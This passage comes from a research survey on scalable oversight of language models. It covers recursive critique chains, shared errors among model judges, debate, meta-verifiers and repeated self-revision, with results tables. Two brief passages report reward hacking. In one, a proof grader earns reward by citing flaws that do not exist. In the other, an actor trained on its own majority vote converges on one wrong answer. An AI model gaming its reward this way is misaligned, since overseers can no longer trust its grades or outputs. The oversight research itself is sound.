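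Politeness doesn't soften people's actions as it can their words. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who gives up politely but buys nothing. But the absence of an action is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy an answer, and that users are more likely to copy some answers than others. Collecting such data also raises privacy concerns, since screen recordings can contain sensitive information and companies could track people without their consent.

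### FeedbackWriter: people editing a model's critiques

In RELIEF, a model interprets what people do. A model can instead draft critiques and leave a person to decide which to use. Lu, Ju and colleagues tested this in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomized trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an economics course at the University of Michigan.

Students wrote two essays and revised each one after receiving feedback. For the first essay, the researchers randomly assigned some of the assistants to use FeedbackWriter and the rest to use the same interface without AI suggestions. The two groups swapped for the second essay. For each rubric item, FeedbackWriter used GPT-4o to highlight relevant sentences, judge whether the essay met the criterion and draft a comment meant to guide the student without giving away the answer. The comment boxes started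 empty, so students received only what an assistant inserted.

Average scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision with AI assistance, and from 50% to 67% with human feedback alone. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated that AI assistance had an advantage of 5 percentage points, with an effect size of 0.50 standard deviations. The unadjusted gains differ by about 0.4 standard deviations.

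The assistants overturned 11.3% of GPT-4o's judgements, and about half of their comments used its drafts. With AI, they wrote an average of 286 words of feedback per essay, compared with 157 without it, and spent about the same time on each essay. The trial can't separate the effect of better comments from the effect of more comments.

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in a Princeton machine learning course where course assistants could choose whether to give feedback. AI drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points and made the feedback longer, but students rated it no more useful.

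Another weakness of the FeedbackWriter trial is that GPT-4o scored the essays with the same procedure it used to judge them for feedback. If it misread a criterion, a student who followed its advice could gain marks for satisfying the misreading. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of its verdicts, but Lu and colleagues don't report whether the errors favoured the AI-assisted group. The trial also had no group that received AI feedback without human editing, so it doesn't show how much the assistants' corrections contributed.

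### From students to models

The trial suggests that critiques can come from a model that checks every criterion and drafts comments, with a person who knows the subject removing the mistakes. This requires detailed criteria, and Lu and colleagues expect FeedbackWriter to be less effective where good writing is hard to reduce to a rubric.

The trial is weaker evidence about training. A student's revised essay corresponds to a repaired website in RELIEF, where the quality of repairs poorly predicted what the actors learned. The test that students took after revising is the closest equivalent to building a new website, and the two groups did not differ significantly on it. The comparison is loose, because the test was optional and each student practised on only one essay at a time, while the actors trained on many websites. Students also had to work out the answers for themselves, whereas RELIEF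 trains an actor to reproduce finished code. Adding a fifth source to RELIEF, critiques drafted by a model and edited by users, would directly test whether such critiques make better training data.

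## Recursive self-critiquing: critics who judge other critics

FeedbackWriter's teaching assistants read a model's comments and decided which to use, so part of their job was to judge critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge critiques to supervise models whose answers they can't evaluate directly.

The proposal starts from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A critique also has to be produced, so Wen and colleagues expect judging a critique to be easier than writing one, and they expect the same at every further level of critique. A reader who can't follow a long proof might still judge an objection to one step, or a reply to that objection. Wen and colleagues compare this to managers who review their subordinates' assessments instead of every detail.

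### The protocol

1. Two people or models answer a question independently and give their reasoning.
2. Two first-order critics read the question and both answers, comment on the reasoning and give their own answer.
3. Two second-order critics read all of this and do the same for the first-order critiques.
4. A third-order critic reads everything so far, including the second-order critiques, and gives a final answer.

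At each level, a critic can side with one of the two texts, accept both or reject both. In one published example, two participants choose which of four options doesn't show the value of traditional crafts, according to a Chinese text. One chooses the option about farm tools. The other chooses the one about medical pottery, because the text mentions only household pottery. Both first-order critics agree with the second participant. A second-order critic also agrees, but points out that one critique's argument about the farm tools is weak.

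The experiments score each critic on whether its final answer to the question is right. A second-order critic can therefore succeed by answering the question on its own, and the score doesn't show whether it judged the critiques well.

### Two ways to vote

A second-order critique takes more effort than a single answer, so it should be compared with something that takes equal effort. Wen and colleagues count every answer or critique as one unit of effort. A first-order critique takes three units (two answers and the critique itself), a second-order critique takes five, and a third-order critique takes seven.

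The first baseline is majority voting at equal effort, with each answer or critique counted as one unit. Seven units allow a vote among seven answers, among five critiques of the same two answers, or among three second-order critiques of the same two critiques. Five units allow a vote among five answers or among three critiques. Higher-order critics have more to read, but counting each answer and critique equally seems reasonable for the human participants, whose average time on mathematics stayed between 14 and 15.5 minutes at every level.

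The second baseline, naive voting, gives one vote to each earlier verdict and adds no new analysis. At the second order, it pools two answers and two critiques. Beating it should show that a critic does more than follow the consensus. But the baseline is weak because it gives the answers as much weight as the critiques, which are more accurate. Naive voting did worse than a single first-order critique in all five human tasks.

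### People judging people

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 university graduates, most with experience in full-time data annotation. They worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | One critique | One second-order critique | Vote among five answers | Vote among three critiques |
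|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading (CET-6) | 49.11 | 58.13 | 60.94 | 55.80 | 60.78 |
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.29 | 82.50 | 90.62 | 81.81 | 86.61 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.56 | 78.65 | 84.38 | 79.69 | 84.38 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.00 | 75.00 | 79.69 | 78.12 | 77.08 |
| Civil service exam | 69.69 | 84.38 | 85.94 | 83.59 | 84.90 |
| Average | 64.33 | 75.73 | 80.31 | 75.80 | 78.75 |

Accuracy rises at each level in every task, but extra effort explains most of the increase. Second-order critiques beat single answers by 16 points on average. A vote among five answers gains 11.5 of those points, and a vote among three critiques gains 14.4.

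That leaves a lead of about 1.6 points, or one question in a set of 64. The lead over voting among critiques is zero in Chinese, close to zero in English, and about one to three questions in the other tasks. Over all 320 questions, the lead is five questions.

The evidence is better for the first level, where a single critique used three units but was about as accurate on average as a vote among five answers.

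Only mathematics and English went on to the third order. Accuracy rose from 90.62% at the second order to 93.75% at the third in mathematics, and from 60.94% to 67.19% in English. The best votes at equal effort reached 91.15% and 63.28%, so the third-order critics led by about two questions in each task. Chance could easily produce leads of this size. For example, the second-order result in mathematics, 58 right answers out of 64, has a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 96%.

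Participants also became more confident at higher levels and usually finished sooner. On the English questions, average confidence rose from 3.07 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, while average time fell from 18.4 to 14.2 minutes. These changes are more direct evidence that the work became easier, but people may also feel more confident because earlier critics agree with each other.

### People judging models

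The next experiment used harder mathematics and English questions on which Qwen2.5 models did better than the participants. The models wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person was the final critic. The table shows human accuracy, followed in brackets by the accuracy of the model outputs being judged.

| Task and model | Person alone | First-order critic | Second-order critic | Third-order critic |
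|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.75 | 53.12 (46.09) | 56.25 (47.66) | 54.69 (50.78) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.75 | 68.75 (63.28) | 70.31 (61.72) | 65.62 (64.06) |
| English, 7B | 34.38 | 59.38 (52.34) | 67.19 (61.72) | 64.06 (64.84) |
| English, 72B | 34.38 | 67.19 (65.62) | 64.06 (65.62) | 71.88 (67.97) |

People were more accurate than the outputs they judged in 10 of 12 comparisons, and their average advantage across all 12 was 4.2 points. This is encouraging, since the same people did much worse than the models when the people worked alone. However, the experiment didn't test a vote among several model answers, which might have done as well as adding a person.

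Going from the second order to the third lowered human accuracy in three of the four settings and raised it in one. These changes are small and don't support the claim that judging keeps getting easier.

Wen and colleagues also removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong include the cases where supervision matters most, because every answer and critique may contain the same mistake.

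### Models judging models

When models filled every role, critics at all levels struggled to beat the first answers. Wen and colleagues then looked more closely at Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B on five sets of questions, keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly sometimes, but less than 70% of the time.

First-order critiques raised average accuracy here from 26.1% to 31.7%. Higher-order critiques did not raise it further, averaging 30.5% at the second order and 31.5% at the third. Second-order critics did worse than first-order critics in seven of the ten combinations of model and question set.

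On this subset, the comparison with voting among answers is misleading. A model's most common answer to a hard question is often wrong, so voting can lower the score. On the MATH questions, Gemma scored 22.82% with single answers and 19.90% with a vote.

The results also depend on what the critic has to judge. The table shows how often critics gave the right final answer.

| Texts being judged | Gemma, first order | Gemma, third order | Qwen, first order | Qwen, third order |
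|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When the two texts agreed, Qwen nearly always followed them, whether they were right or wrong. When they disagreed, it did little better than chance. Gemma's first-order critics sometimes recovered from two wrong answers, but its third-order critics hardly ever recovered from two wrong critiques.

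These small models from 2024 had no special training in judging critiques, so the results don't show what current models could do, particularly after such training.

### Why shared errors limit every rule

Suppose a critic accepts any answer that both texts agree on and, when one is right and the other wrong, picks the right one with probability b. Its gain in accuracy over a single text is then:

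gain = (b − 0.5) × share of questions with one right and one wrong text

Qwen's first-order critics have a b of about 0.55. If one text is right and the other wrong on 42% of questions, they gain about 2.3 points. Even a perfect critic would gain only 21 points, because it could not help on questions where both texts are wrong.

The number of such questions depends on how often the two sources make mistakes together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two sources with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation r between their errors:

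both wrong = e₁e₂ + r × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

If two critics each have an error rate of 30% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 9% of questions. A correlation of 0.4 raises this to 17.4%, so the best possible accuracy for a third critic that only chooses between the two falls from 91% to 82.6%. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39.

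Voting has a similar limit. The same study estimates the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Seven votes with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes, and adding more votes at that correlation can't raise the equivalent above 2.6. Reweighting the votes barely helped. Errors may be even more correlated in a critique chain, since each critic has read the earlier arguments.

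Unlike a majority vote, however, a critic can side with a minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote reached only 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A critic that could recognise the one sound argument would beat the vote, but Qwen's results on mixed pairs show that this can be difficult.

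Using models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers on models' internal activations to predict whether the models treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to share more errors.

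Some errors that models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the error can't be detected this way, because their answers are as consistent as if both were right.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove within a formal model that adding judges can't help if each added judge sees only the previous judge's output, because any evidence the first judge leaves out is lost to the rest. Their result doesn't apply to judges who look at the original text again, as Wen and colleagues' critics do. It would apply if people read only the last critique because the answer was too hard to follow, which is the situation the proposal is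 meant for.

### How it differs from debate

In *debate*, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Recursive critics, by contrast, can agree with each other, and the next critic can reject them both. This avoids forcing any critic to defend a wrong answer, but removes the incentive to find an opponent's mistakes. Wen and colleagues don't test the two methods against each other.

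A newer experiment suggests that extra levels of argument may add little. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model defended its solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions.

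In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, these explanations are tentative. In the later rounds, the two sides answered each other, and a reply to an objection works much like a second-order critique. Removing these rounds had no measurable effect, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit.

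*SLMJury* also found no benefit from discussion between model judges. In this 2026 study, no debate outperformed its best judge, and the best panel of three improved on the best judge by only 0.06 points.

People may gain more from such exchanges than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference its title describes, and Wen and colleagues found that people gained more than models from reading critiques.

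### Training a critic of critics

Models may need training to judge critiques well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. At first, they rewarded the model only for matching experts' grades, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade but citing a flaw that wasn't there. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH address this problem with human critiques.

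Their solution was a *meta-verifier*, a second-order critic trained on experts' ratings of the first model's critiques. It checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. The reward became:

reward = format × closeness to the expert's grade × meta-verifier's rating

A critique with the right grade but a rating of 0.5 therefore gets only half the reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate. The meta-verifier provided both the ratings and the reward, so the ratings aren't independent evidence that the critiques improved.

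Later, the researchers used both models to grade new proofs without human help. The first model examines each proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each reported problem is real. If enough of the critiques that gave a proof its lowest grade pass this check, the proof receives that grade. A proof gets a 1 only if the models find no valid problem. All other proofs go to human experts or are left out of the training data.

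This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose six of eight critiques find no problem and two identify a fatal gap. A simple vote would accept the proof, but if the rule requires two confirmed objections and the meta-verifier confirms both, the proof gets a 0. The rule suits proofs because a single real gap invalidates a proof.

Shao and colleagues say that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one, but they don't measure the difference. Their claim agrees with Wen and colleagues' hypothesis. In spot checks, the automatic grades agreed well with experts' grades. Experts also graded the final model's proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition, and it scored 118 out of 120. That result reflects the whole system, including a very large amount of computation, so it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

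*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared second-order critiques with voting more directly. A model checked each step of a mathematics solution without an answer key. In one condition, it then criticised and corrected its own check. In others, it made 16 separate checks and took a vote. The researchers trained judges on the results and tested how well the judges found the first error in a solution.

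| Source of training data | Judge gives verdicts only | Judge also explains |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, criticised and corrected | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the overall verdict, then criticism | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Criticising a check helped, but voting helped more. Voting had an advantage in this comparison because it used 16 checks, while the other method used one check, one critique and one correction. Adding criticism after the vote slightly improved one type of judge and made the other worse.

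Voting can fail when it supplies the reward directly. Rahman and colleagues also trained an actor to match the most common of its own 16 answers. After about 150 steps, the actor learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward.

### Work without a right answer

Wen and colleagues used only questions with fixed answers, and the human tasks were all multiple choice. When two critics choose different options, they disagree, and a vote can settle the matter. But critics of an essay may raise different objections that are both valid, so there may be no single verdict to vote on. Essays with planted flaws, like the summaries Saunders and colleagues used in 2022, could partly test the method on open-ended work. A second-order critic would have to distinguish a critique that found the planted flaw from one that invented a different flaw.

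Critics who judge other critics would have many flawed critiques to correct. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed model critiques of AI agents' work. On data analysis tasks, they rated 43% of one model's critiques and 60% of a second model's as accurate and well reasoned. On customer service tasks, the figures were 63% and 58%.

Getting two usefully different critiques may also be difficult. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers, found that three AI reviewers of the same paper often raised much the same points. A second-order critic comparing two such reviews would have few differences to judge.

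The *Meta-Rewarding* method trains a model on open-ended requests by having it write answers, judge them and then judge its own judgements. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), the model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. Models grade the answers in both benchmarks, and the gains include the effect of training on better answers as well as better judgements.

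*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four human reviewers rated a research paper with the help of a detailed AI critique. All four found this easier than writing a full review. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. They may have agreed more closely because the critique helped them see the paper's quality more clearly, or because it led them all to focus on the same issues and overlook the rest.

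## RefineBench: what happens to answers over five rounds of revision

In Wen and colleagues' chains, each critique comes from a new critic. In a simpler kind of chain, one actor revises the same answer repeatedly. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models this way, with five rounds for each model (a first answer and up to four revisions).

### Problems and checklists

The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Nearly half are in mathematics and statistics, 19% in the humanities and social sciences, and 14% in law. The essay questions come mainly from South Korean universities and the California bar exam.

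Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. The conference version of *REFINEBENCH* (2026) includes an essay question with seven passages, the first about hate crimes against Asian Americans. The essay has to explain the causes and discuss solutions. One checklist question is whether the essay identifies the core phenomenon in the first passage, and another is whether it uses ideas from the next four passages to explain it.

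For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers corrected it. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 checklist items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and its verdicts matched human verdicts 90% of the time in a small sample. An answer passes only if it meets every item, but Lee and colleagues also report the average share of items met.

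### Revising with and without feedback

In *self-refinement*, the model receives the problem and its previous answer, then either revises the answer or stops. In *guided refinement*, it also receives the checklist items that its previous answer failed. The table shows results for seven models as percentages.

| Model | Passed, first answer | Passed, round 5 unaided | Passed, round 5 guided | Items met, first answer | Items met, round 5 unaided |
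|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 | 67.9 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 | 44.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 | 35.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 | 17.9 | 11.5 |

Unaided revision made little difference to the pass rate, which fell for 20 of the 34 models and rose for 14, never by more than 2.6 points. On law problems, however, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.0. GPT-5 improved little in law but more in mathematics and statistics.

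With feedback, 11 models finished above 90%. GPT-5 had the second-best first answers but finished below DeepSeek-R1, which started at 8.1%. A 10,000-token limit may have cut off some of GPT-5's answers, which would also explain why its first answers met fewer items than GPT-4.1's despite passing more often. All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may revise better without help.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the models struggled to find problems or to fix them. They gave two models the full checklist but no advice on how to meet it. After five rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% without the checklist, and Llama-3.1-70B passed 48.2%, compared with 4.6%. Most of the gain came in the first revision. In another test, models that received feedback on only half of the items fixed those but made little progress on the rest.

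The models could evidently make many of the changes once they knew what to change. A failed checklist item may identify an error that a careful reader could find, such as one in a mathematical proof. But it may also reveal a point that the examiners wanted in an essay and that the model wouldn't find by rereading. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put the rubric in an untrained actor's prompt and its score rose sharply. The guided results therefore partly measure how well a model can follow a marking scheme.

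### DeepSeek-R1 from round to round

Lee and colleagues also counted how often DeepSeek-R1's unaided revisions made right answers wrong, made wrong answers right, kept right answers right or left wrong answers wrong. ReCrit bases its rewards on the same four transitions after a single revision. Lee and colleagues describe these as transitions between answers, but they probably counted checklist items, because the percentages match the share of items met and not the much lower pass rate.

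| Revision | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 53.3% |
| Second | 25.0% | 19.1% | 8.1% | 47.8% |

The first revision changed 4% of the verdicts. The second changed 27.2%, mostly for the worse. Few verdicts changed in the third and fourth revisions, when more than 64% of items stayed wrong and about 32% to 34% stayed right.

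DeepSeek-R1 isn't typical. Its share of items met fell by 10.3 points over the five rounds, the largest fall of any model tested.

Some of the changes may be judge errors. As in the ReCrit example, if the judge erred independently on 10% of items in each round, 18% of unchanged items would seem to change. The first revision changed far fewer verdicts than that, so the judge must have repeated most of its errors. If the actor rewrote more of the text in the second revision, many of the 8.1% of items that seemed to improve could be noise. Noise can't easily explain the net loss of 11 points, because random errors in both directions would roughly cancel.

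### Harm and recovery rates

The percentages in the table depend partly on how many items were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates this effect from the actor's behaviour by using two rates:

- The harm rate, h, is the share of right answers that a revision makes wrong.
- The recovery rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right.

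If a is the share of answers that are right before a revision, the share afterwards is:

next accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong answers that the actor repairs. The change in accuracy is therefore (1 − a)r − ah. It is zero when:

a = r ÷ (r + h)

On average, revision raises accuracy that starts below this level and lowers accuracy that starts above it. If both rates stay fixed, repeated revision moves accuracy towards this level, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − h − r.

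This explains why revision can harm a model that is good at fixing its mistakes. In Zhang's experiments, Llama-3.1-70B answered 89.3% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly at first. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But the model started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so accuracy fell to 88.2%. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy if a model starts above about 86.5% and raises it if the model starts below that. A model that started at 80% would gain about 2.6 points.

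Before DeepSeek-R1's first revision, 45.3% of items were right. The revision turned 2.6% of all items from right to wrong, a harm rate of 2.6 ÷ 45.3, or about 5.7%. It turned 1.4% from wrong to right, a recovery rate of 1.4 ÷ 54.7, or about 2.6%. If these rates had stayed fixed, accuracy would have fallen slowly, to about 41% after four revisions, and eventually settled at about 31%. The measured accuracy after four revisions was 34.5%.

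The second revision had a harm rate of about 43% and a recovery rate of about 14.5%, which imply a long-run accuracy of about 25%. Two more revisions at these rates would have lowered accuracy from 33.7% to between 26% and 27%, but it rose slightly to 34.5%. The first revision's rates predict too small a fall and the second's too large, so measuring a single revision isn't enough to forecast the result of several.

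One reason is that the formula treats all right answers as equally easy to spoil. The second revision cut the share of items met from 44.3% to 33.7%, but the share of answers that passed in full barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. The revision seems to have mainly damaged answers that were already incomplete. Once the most fragile items have been spoiled, the right ones that remain may be harder to spoil. An actor can also stop revising, in which case its harm and recovery rates are both zero and its accuracy stays at its current level, whatever the earlier rates implied.

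Lee and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 stopped looking for new problems. Its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first answer and contained fewer signs of checking, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". In one example from the third round, it concluded that its solution was complete and needed no substantial changes. Less checking could explain why it repaired so little. But the reasoning got shorter at the first revision, which did little damage, so this doesn't explain why the second revision was so much worse.

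### How a wrong draft affects the next attempt

An actor that reads its previous answer may also repeat the mistakes in it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models on mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. They selected problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time. Each tested model either attempted a problem from scratch or first saw one or two wrong solutions, with instructions to check them step by step before writing its own.

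The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no draft and with one wrong draft. The mathematics problems come from HMMT 2025, a student competition. The science problems come from GPQA-Diamond, which the researchers used only with open-weight models.

| Model | Mathematics, no draft | Mathematics, wrong draft | Science, no draft | Science, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | – | – |
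| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 47.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 57.6 | 34.2 |

The strongest models lost little or nothing, although they were tested on only 21 problems. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points in mathematics and often more on other tasks.

The wrong drafts also influenced how the models approached a problem. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 1, 2, 3 and 8, one solution is (8 − 2) × (3 + 1). Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the *tree edit distance* measures how much one tree must change to match another. By this measure, models that had seen a wrong draft produced trees closer to it than models that had not.

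Telling a model that the draft was wrong and warning it not to copy the answer usually didn't restore its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the model had recognised the error itself. There, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. A critique that correctly rejects an answer may therefore not restore accuracy while the model can still see that answer.

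The researchers then had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy gradually declined, while majority voting among independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

A wrong draft lowers recovery by making a fresh, correct approach less likely, so contextual drag could help explain why most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong items stayed wrong. It doesn't directly explain why so many right items became wrong, since correct drafts generally helped the models. But an essay can contain both good and bad parts, and the bad parts might affect how the actor rewrites the good ones, which the experiment didn't test.

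One possible remedy is to start again when a draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft, reuse it if it was right and otherwise solve the problem from scratch. On one set of competition problems, the model's accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% the original model scored with no draft. Gains on three other sets were only 2 to 7 points, and the trained model became worse at using correct drafts.

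Another method has the model outline a strategy without seeing the draft, then use the outline to keep only the draft's useful steps. When Qwen3-32B was given a wrong draft, this raised its science score from 34.2% to 58.4%, about the same as with no draft. The method worked less well in other tests and required at least twice as much compute.

### When repeated revision does help

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The model writes eight independent solutions to a mathematics problem and works on each for four rounds. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote among the eight final answers determines which one is used.

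On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. The score of the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 79.0% to 81.6%. Revisions kept correcting wrong answers over the rounds and spoiled few right ones.

However, these counts are for the majority vote. Revising a single solution was much less reliable, and for some models and rounds the correction step spoiled more answers than it fixed. The vote can hide this damage. Suppose six of eight solutions to one problem are right and revision spoils two of them. The vote stays right unless all four wrong solutions agree and force a tie. On another problem, three solutions are right and four share the same wrong answer, so repairing one of those four makes the vote right. Revision has then spoiled two solutions and repaired only one, but the vote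 has improved on one problem and worsened on neither.

Voting gave the same protection in a published geometry example. One solution had the right answer, 28°, in the second and third rounds but changed to 112° in the fourth. Five of the other seven solutions ended at 28°, so the vote was still right.

RefineBench follows a single answer, so it has no such protection. The models in Bilal and colleagues' study also often started with low accuracy. The formula for next accuracy predicts larger gains in that case, because there are more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to make wrong.

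Most of Qwen2.5-1.5B's improvement came from rewriting and correcting, since it still reached 55.6% on MATH500 without the critique stage. The method needs 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for the simple vote. Bilal and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote using the same amount of computing, but they found that extra solutions mostly repeated the same few approaches, so a larger vote might not have closed the gap.

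More rounds didn't always help either. With eight solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 27.5% on a set of competition problems after three rounds, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. The method also works only with answers that can be counted, which rules out a direct vote among eight different essays.

### When to keep the first answer

A simpler way to avoid harm is to revise only when it is likely to help. Zhang compared three policies for 29 open-weight models: keep every first answer, revise every answer, or revise only those selected by a *gate*. The gate is a small classifier that uses signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. The tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and correlation).

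Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in four contrasting cases.

| Model and test | Keep first answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
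| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7 | 40.4 | 80.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate beat both fixed policies by allowing helpful revisions and blocking many harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the gain came from revision itself. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate missed a gain of more than 27 points. A gate therefore needs to be compared with both fixed policies, because a gain over the first answer may show only that revision works.

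Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because some gates may have been tested on data used to develop them. Length limits and how a program extracts answers can also affect the rates. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's large gain may come from repairing answers that were cut off or badly formatted.

The wording of the request also affects the results. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to check the answer lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to change the answer led models to spoil more additional correct answers than they fixed. The two rates therefore depend on the prompt and the task as well as the model.

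The best policy also depends on the cost of a mistake. If spoiling a right answer is λ times as bad as failing to repair a wrong one, revision is worthwhile only when:

a < r ÷ (r + λh)

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19.1% of its right answers when revising (the harm rate) and fixed 35.0% of its wrong ones (the recovery rate). If spoiling an answer counts as much as fixing one, revision helps as long as the model's initial accuracy is below about 65%. If spoiling a right answer is three times as bad, that limit falls to about 38%. The model started at 17.4%, so revision would still be the better choice. Zhang proposes this kind of weighting but tests only equal weights.

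On essays, both rates would depend on a judge's labels. A judge that favoured revised text would overstate recovery and understate harm, so following the rule would lead to too many revisions.

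## How to reward a chain of several critiques

RefineBench shows how answers change over several rounds of revision, but training on such a chain also requires a rule that turns all the steps into a reward. Suppose an actor answers a question and revises its answer three times, each time after a new critique. This gives four versions of the answer and three transitions between them. Xu and colleagues left longer chains to future work, so the totals below are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

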